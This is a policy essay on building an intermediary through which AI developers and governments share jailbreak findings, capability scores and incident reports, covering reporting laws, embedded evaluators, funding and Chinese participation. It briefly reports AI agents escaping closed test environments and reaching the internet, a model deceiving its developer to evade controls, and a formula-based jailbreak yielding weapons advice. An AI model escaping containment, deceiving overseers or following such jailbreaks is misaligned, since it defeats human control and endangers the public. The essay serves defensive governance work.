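| California's frontier AI law | Reports of critical safety incidents | The state's emergency services office | To other state bodies and the federal government, with an anonymous yearly summary for the public |
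| White House accord | Outside auditors' checks on a company's controls | A committee of the company's board | The accord doesn't require it |
| Embedded evaluators | Assessments by outsiders working inside a company | The company and, in part, the public | Yes, after redactions |
| Gold Eagle | Reports of software vulnerabilities | US agencies and companies that can patch them | Yes, to others that need the patch |
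| US–China channel | Warnings of serious incidents | The other government | Not yet settled |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours.

The European and Californian reporting duties mostly begin once something has gone wrong. California's law, as passed in 2025, treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, unless the deception happens during a test. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and resulted from a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Neither the European nor the Californian law would usually cover a jailbreak that no criminal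 has used yet, and neither requires the authorities to warn other developers.

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An audit can uncover a weakness before anyone exploits it, but periodic audits are too slow to spread news of a working attack.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy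 Roundup* (2026), a separate Senate bill would create a voluntary reporting system.

The White House accord, which six companies signed in September, relies on the companies themselves. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, staff who check the controls, outside auditors who recheck them, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. An auditor who found a broken safeguard would therefore report it to the company's directors.

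Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the accord sets no deadlines and requires no reports to regulators. They add that President Trump's new task force is developing government mechanisms for reporting hacks and other AI incidents, but that it isn't a regulator, so its recommendations would need enforceable rules to back them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

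In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company and can see much of what its own staff see. Six employees of the non-profit METR now have offices, computers and internal access at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

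Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A sharing body would have to solve the same problem.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, get six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce also says that its access isn't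 comparable to an employee's.

METR will also assess OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It will therefore have staff working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If METR finds a flaw at OpenAI that Anthropic's models probably share, it can warn Anthropic only if its agreement with OpenAI allows it.

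### A clearinghouse and a hotline

Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, already does much of what an AI body would have to do, but for ordinary software. It takes in vulnerability reports, ranks them and coordinates checks, according to EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. If an AI model discovers a vulnerability in a hospital's database software, the hospital and other users can learn of it through Gold Eagle, but a jailbreak of the model itself is a different kind of flaw.

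Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the initiative mainly coordinates repairs rather than ordering them. When it launched in July, the administration hadn't said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). An AI body would need to settle this at the start, because developers would want to know before they sent anything.

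The channel between the United States and China is less developed. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for superintelligence, the president's preferred term. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that in mid-November the two governments were still developing the channel, which would cover serious incidents involving either country's models.

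A hotline is useful if, say, an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and Beijing needs to know quickly that the attack wasn't deliberate. But each government can share only what it knows, and Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in both countries don't currently give their governments the information the hotline would need.

### Proposals for a new body

The scientists' open letter of October proposes the strictest design. According to Report, its signatories, from 34 countries, consider voluntary commitments inadequate and think the international registry of security incidents should eventually be public. Such a body could have recorded the summer's escapes from test environments in one place. It would be less suited to exchange A, where a few developers need a dangerous method immediately and nobody else should have it.

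More than 20 national leaders made a broader proposal in September, calling for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly an institution backed by the United Nations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A UN institution could include countries that the Network of ten testing offices leaves out, but governments would have to negotiate its powers first.

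Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning a standards authority that would set rules for reporting incidents but would have no government oversight. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration considered a different version, an independent regulator with industry input.

Two research proposals focus on sharing findings. Longpre and colleagues propose a common system for reporting flaws, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a coordinator. Both are more modest than a world regulator and would be easier to start, but neither would force anyone to repair a model.

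### Three ways to build it

In the earlier example, Microsoft's testers defeated their model's safeguards with a spreadsheet formula. Suppose the French developer Mistral has the same weakness. The route between them depends on who runs the body:

| | National institutes | Independent intermediary | Industry club with government observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Microsoft, the American institute, the French institute, Mistral | Microsoft, the intermediary, Mistral | Microsoft, then Mistral if it is a member |
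| Who could stop the warning | Either government | The intermediary, under its published rules | Microsoft, or the club through its admission rules |
| Main strength | Can handle state secrets | Can reach firms in many countries quickly | Could start soonest |
| Main weakness | Depends on relations between governments | Has no power to order repairs | Leaves non-members unprotected |

The institutes already know one another and don't sell models. But the White House temporarily blocked early access for Britain's institute, which showed how quickly politics can close this route. Capacity is another problem. Lee and Hedlin put the American testing office's yearly budget at 15 million dollars, compared with almost 90 million for Britain's. The American office's director left in July after three months in the job.

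Developers in a club such as the Frontier Model Forum can share findings without the delay of going through two governments. The Forum could invite officials to observe its exchanges and see whether members share serious findings or only trivial ones, but members might then discuss their worst problems elsewhere. To prevent this, the Forum could keep officials out of individual cases and give them regular counts of findings, recipients and fixes, which an independent person would check against the records.

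For exchange A, an independent intermediary best combines speed and reach. It could warn companies that would never qualify for the Forum, without needing two governments to agree each time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that developers will trust an outsider with secrets under some conditions. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each, and the companies approved what it could disclose before it wrote the public version. That was a planned study, so it is weaker evidence that companies would report an embarrassing jailbreak the day they found it.

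### One jailbreak, from submission to publication

With an intermediary, the spreadsheet jailbreak might take the following route. The times and numbers are invented.

| Step | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Monday morning | Microsoft sends the exact text, the model version and the conditions for using them |
| Verification | Monday afternoon | The intermediary tries the attack 100 times on models from eight developers; it works on Microsoft's and two others |
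| Removal of company detail | Monday evening | Staff delete Microsoft's name and internal file names, and rewrite the request in their own words |
| Severity rating | Monday evening | They put the finding in the top class, because the models give useful weapons advice |
| Private warning | Monday night | The two other affected developers get the method; the remaining five get a short description |
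| Time to fix | Seven days | Each affected developer chooses its own repair, and the intermediary repeats the 100 attempts |
| Notice to governments | Thursday | The intermediary tells the institutes what kind of danger it found and how many developers share it, without the method |
| Publication | Three months later | It publishes the general lesson and how long the repairs took |

Verifying a reported attack saves developers from investigating false alarms and shows which of them need to know about it. But a developer would normally block an account that asked for weapons advice 100 times, so developers would have to give the intermediary test accounts in advance. The intermediary would also need specialists to judge whether a model's advice would work. For some weapons, only a government laboratory may have the necessary knowledge.

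Removing Microsoft's name gives only modest protection, because there are so few frontier developers. The intermediary should therefore also limit how recipients use the finding, as the Egmont Group does for financial intelligence.

The severity rating could prevent disputes like the one in June over a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the US Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Dario Amodei refused, calling the problem a "narrow potential jailbreak", and the government imposed export controls. Officials initially demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible.

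Anthropic has since been developing shared standards for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A rating could combine how much harm the answers could do, how often the attack works, how many models it affects and how much skill it takes. Both sides would then at least be arguing about the same measurements, though the rating wouldn't settle whether to withdraw a model. The companies shouldn't rate flaws in their own models, because each would have a reason to choose a lower rating.

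Developers can often fix a model within days if it runs on their own computers, for example by adding a filter, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the spreadsheet attack also works on a downloadable model, old copies will stay vulnerable after the developer releases a better version, so publishing the method would never be completely safe. In that case, the intermediary should publish the type of weakness and keep the working text private.

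The three-day wait before telling governments gives developers time to start repairs before officials react. If criminals are already using the attack, three days is too long, and the intermediary should notify developers and governments at the same time. Officials would also learn how many developers had the flaw. In June the American government acted against one company over one jailbreak. If officials had known that several competitors' models had the same weakness, punishing the company named in the report would have made less sense.

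### Scores and release dates

The dangerous-capability scores of unreleased models (exchange B) need different treatment, because the score itself is the trade secret. An average hides little when only a few companies contribute. If two developers contribute and the average is 40, the one that scored 30 knows that the other scored 50. If three contribute and the average is the same, it knows that the other two average 45.

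An intermediary could instead report only whether any unreleased model had crossed an agreed threshold, such as completing a realistic attack on a power grid without human help. Because there are few developers, competitors might still guess whose model it was, so the intermediary should warn governments first, and competitors only when they have something to repair. METR's report followed a slower version of this arrangement, and the companies approved what METR could disclose.

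The planned release date in exchange C should stay out, because competitors don't need it and the antitrust risk is high. A government that wants time to examine a new model can ask the developer directly. If Microsoft's report said the jailbreak had delayed a launch from March to June, the intermediary should delete that sentence before a competitor reads it.

Developers who want to agree on a pause should do so in a separate forum from the one where they share safety findings. In the lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, the plaintiffs can ask for the companies' internal messages. If one body handled both subjects, a similar lawsuit could expose years of confidential reports about jailbreaks.

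### What companies should have to report

The hardest choice is whether to make reporting compulsory. It seems best to require companies to report only findings in the top severity class and cases in which a model gets out of a closed test environment, and to leave other reporting voluntary. This requirement would have applied when OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May.

A company that has to report whatever it finds may decide to run fewer tests. This is a serious problem because a test that is never run leaves no findings to report. Auditors and embedded evaluators could help by checking what a company tests for as well as reading its results. If a developer quietly dropped its nerve-agent tests, an evaluator with access to the testing schedule could notice.

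The body could impose the duty on its members by contract, but a company could escape it by leaving the body. Only national laws could prevent that. Governments could make compliance easier by accepting the body's form as the incident report their own laws require. A developer that had a serious incident would then fill in one form instead of separate ones for the EU, California and New York.

In November 2026 six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed a declaration in which the companies promised to provide early warnings. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The signatories could still use the declaration to start a voluntary exchange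 while governments work on a duty to share findings.

### Whether regulators can use the reports

Any developer that reports a flaw to an outside body has to consider that a prosecutor may read the report. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's article on the suit doesn't say how the state learned of the incidents. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies and is expected to demand documents, according to Baker Botts.

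In an example with invented numbers, sharing a finding costs a firm 2 in staff time and carries a 10 per cent chance that a regulator uses the report to impose a fine of 100. The expected cost of sharing is therefore 12. Hiding the finding carries a 5 per cent chance of discovery and a penalty of 100, so its expected cost is only 5. A government could make hiding more expensive than sharing by raising the penalty above 240, or it could reduce the cost of sharing to 2 by promising not to use the report against the firm.

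Such a promise could also let a careless company escape punishment by confessing. The American rule for pilots' reports is a good model because it protects the report but not evidence from other sources. Under a similar rule, California could use a hospital's records to sue a developer over an attack on the hospital, but could not use the developer's confidential warning to its competitors. The protection should apply only to prompt and complete reports, so that a company could not gain immunity by filing one the night before a lawsuit.

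Legislatures would have to pass laws restricting how courts can use a report, since a body's own rules can't bind courts. One country's law also wouldn't stop another country from using the report. Until several countries had such laws, the intermediary could delete the sender's name and the raw report after verification, which would leave little for a court to demand.

### Who may join, and what they receive

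Competition law favours open, written conditions of entry, and a wider membership would protect more users. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a working attack, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 per cent with six recipients and 33 per cent with twenty.

The body can admit more members without making a leak more likely, because verification lets the intermediary send an attack only to the companies whose models are vulnerable to it. In the spreadsheet example, only two companies received the attack, so the chance of a leak was about 4 per cent, however many members the body had.

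The body should warn any developer whose model a finding affects, but it could reserve test materials and analysis for regular contributors. Outside researchers should be able to submit findings but would rarely need to receive other people's.

To limit what a thief could take, the intermediary should delete working attacks once the affected developers have repaired their models, except those it still needs for testing, which it should store on computers without an internet connection. It also has to publish a rule for leaks. A member that leaked an attack could lose access the same day, before a slower inquiry decided whether to expel it.

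### Developers in China

Advanced Chinese models are often free to download, so an attack on one can endanger people anywhere. Those flaws would go unrepaired if the body excluded the models' developers, but including them could give the Chinese government attacks that still worked on American models. That fear is reasonable, especially because a 2021 Chinese regulation already requires companies to report many software vulnerabilities to the government within two days.

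An intermediary could warn a Chinese developer without admitting it as a full member. For example, it could test the spreadsheet attack on a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model and, if the attack worked, send DeepSeek the method once American and European developers had repaired their hosted models. Users of the Chinese model would wait about a week longer for a fix. Chinese companies would rightly call this unequal, and the same rule would have to apply in reverse when they discovered an attack first.

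China's government could also receive notices, but it has no specialised office like the American or British institute to handle them. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight there as divided among the internet regulator, the industry ministry and several other bodies. China would first have to name a single contact, which it may have to do anyway for its incident channel with the United States.

American companies would need permission from their own government too. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill that would let AI companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety measures, tests and ways to verify results. These subjects are safer to start with than working attacks. For example, sharing a test for whether an agent stays inside its environment doesn't reveal anyone's weaknesses unless someone publishes the scores.

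### Who pays

An intermediary that depends on the companies for money has a reason not to embarrass them. Anthropic will pay Accenture, one of its evaluators, directly, even though they already do business together. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

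Refusing money doesn't remove every conflict of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be a real check because its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke its authority. A month later, Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto METR's findings, which answers part of his objection, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators. A sharing body should therefore appoint its own staff and draw most of its board from outside the companies.

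Government funding would make the body less dependent on developers but more exposed to politics, so a mixture of government and developer funding is safer. Suppose the body costs 30 million dollars a year, twice the budget of the American testing office. Several governments could pay half and the developers the rest in proportion to their revenue, with no company paying more than 6 million and start-ups paying nothing. If everyone committed the money for five years, a developer that disliked a warning couldn't respond by cutting the next year's budget.

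The body should also have the right to say publicly what a company refused to show it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to such a right as essential to Apollo's four-month pilot. With this right, the body could report that a developer had denied it a test account for three months, without revealing anything about the developer's models.
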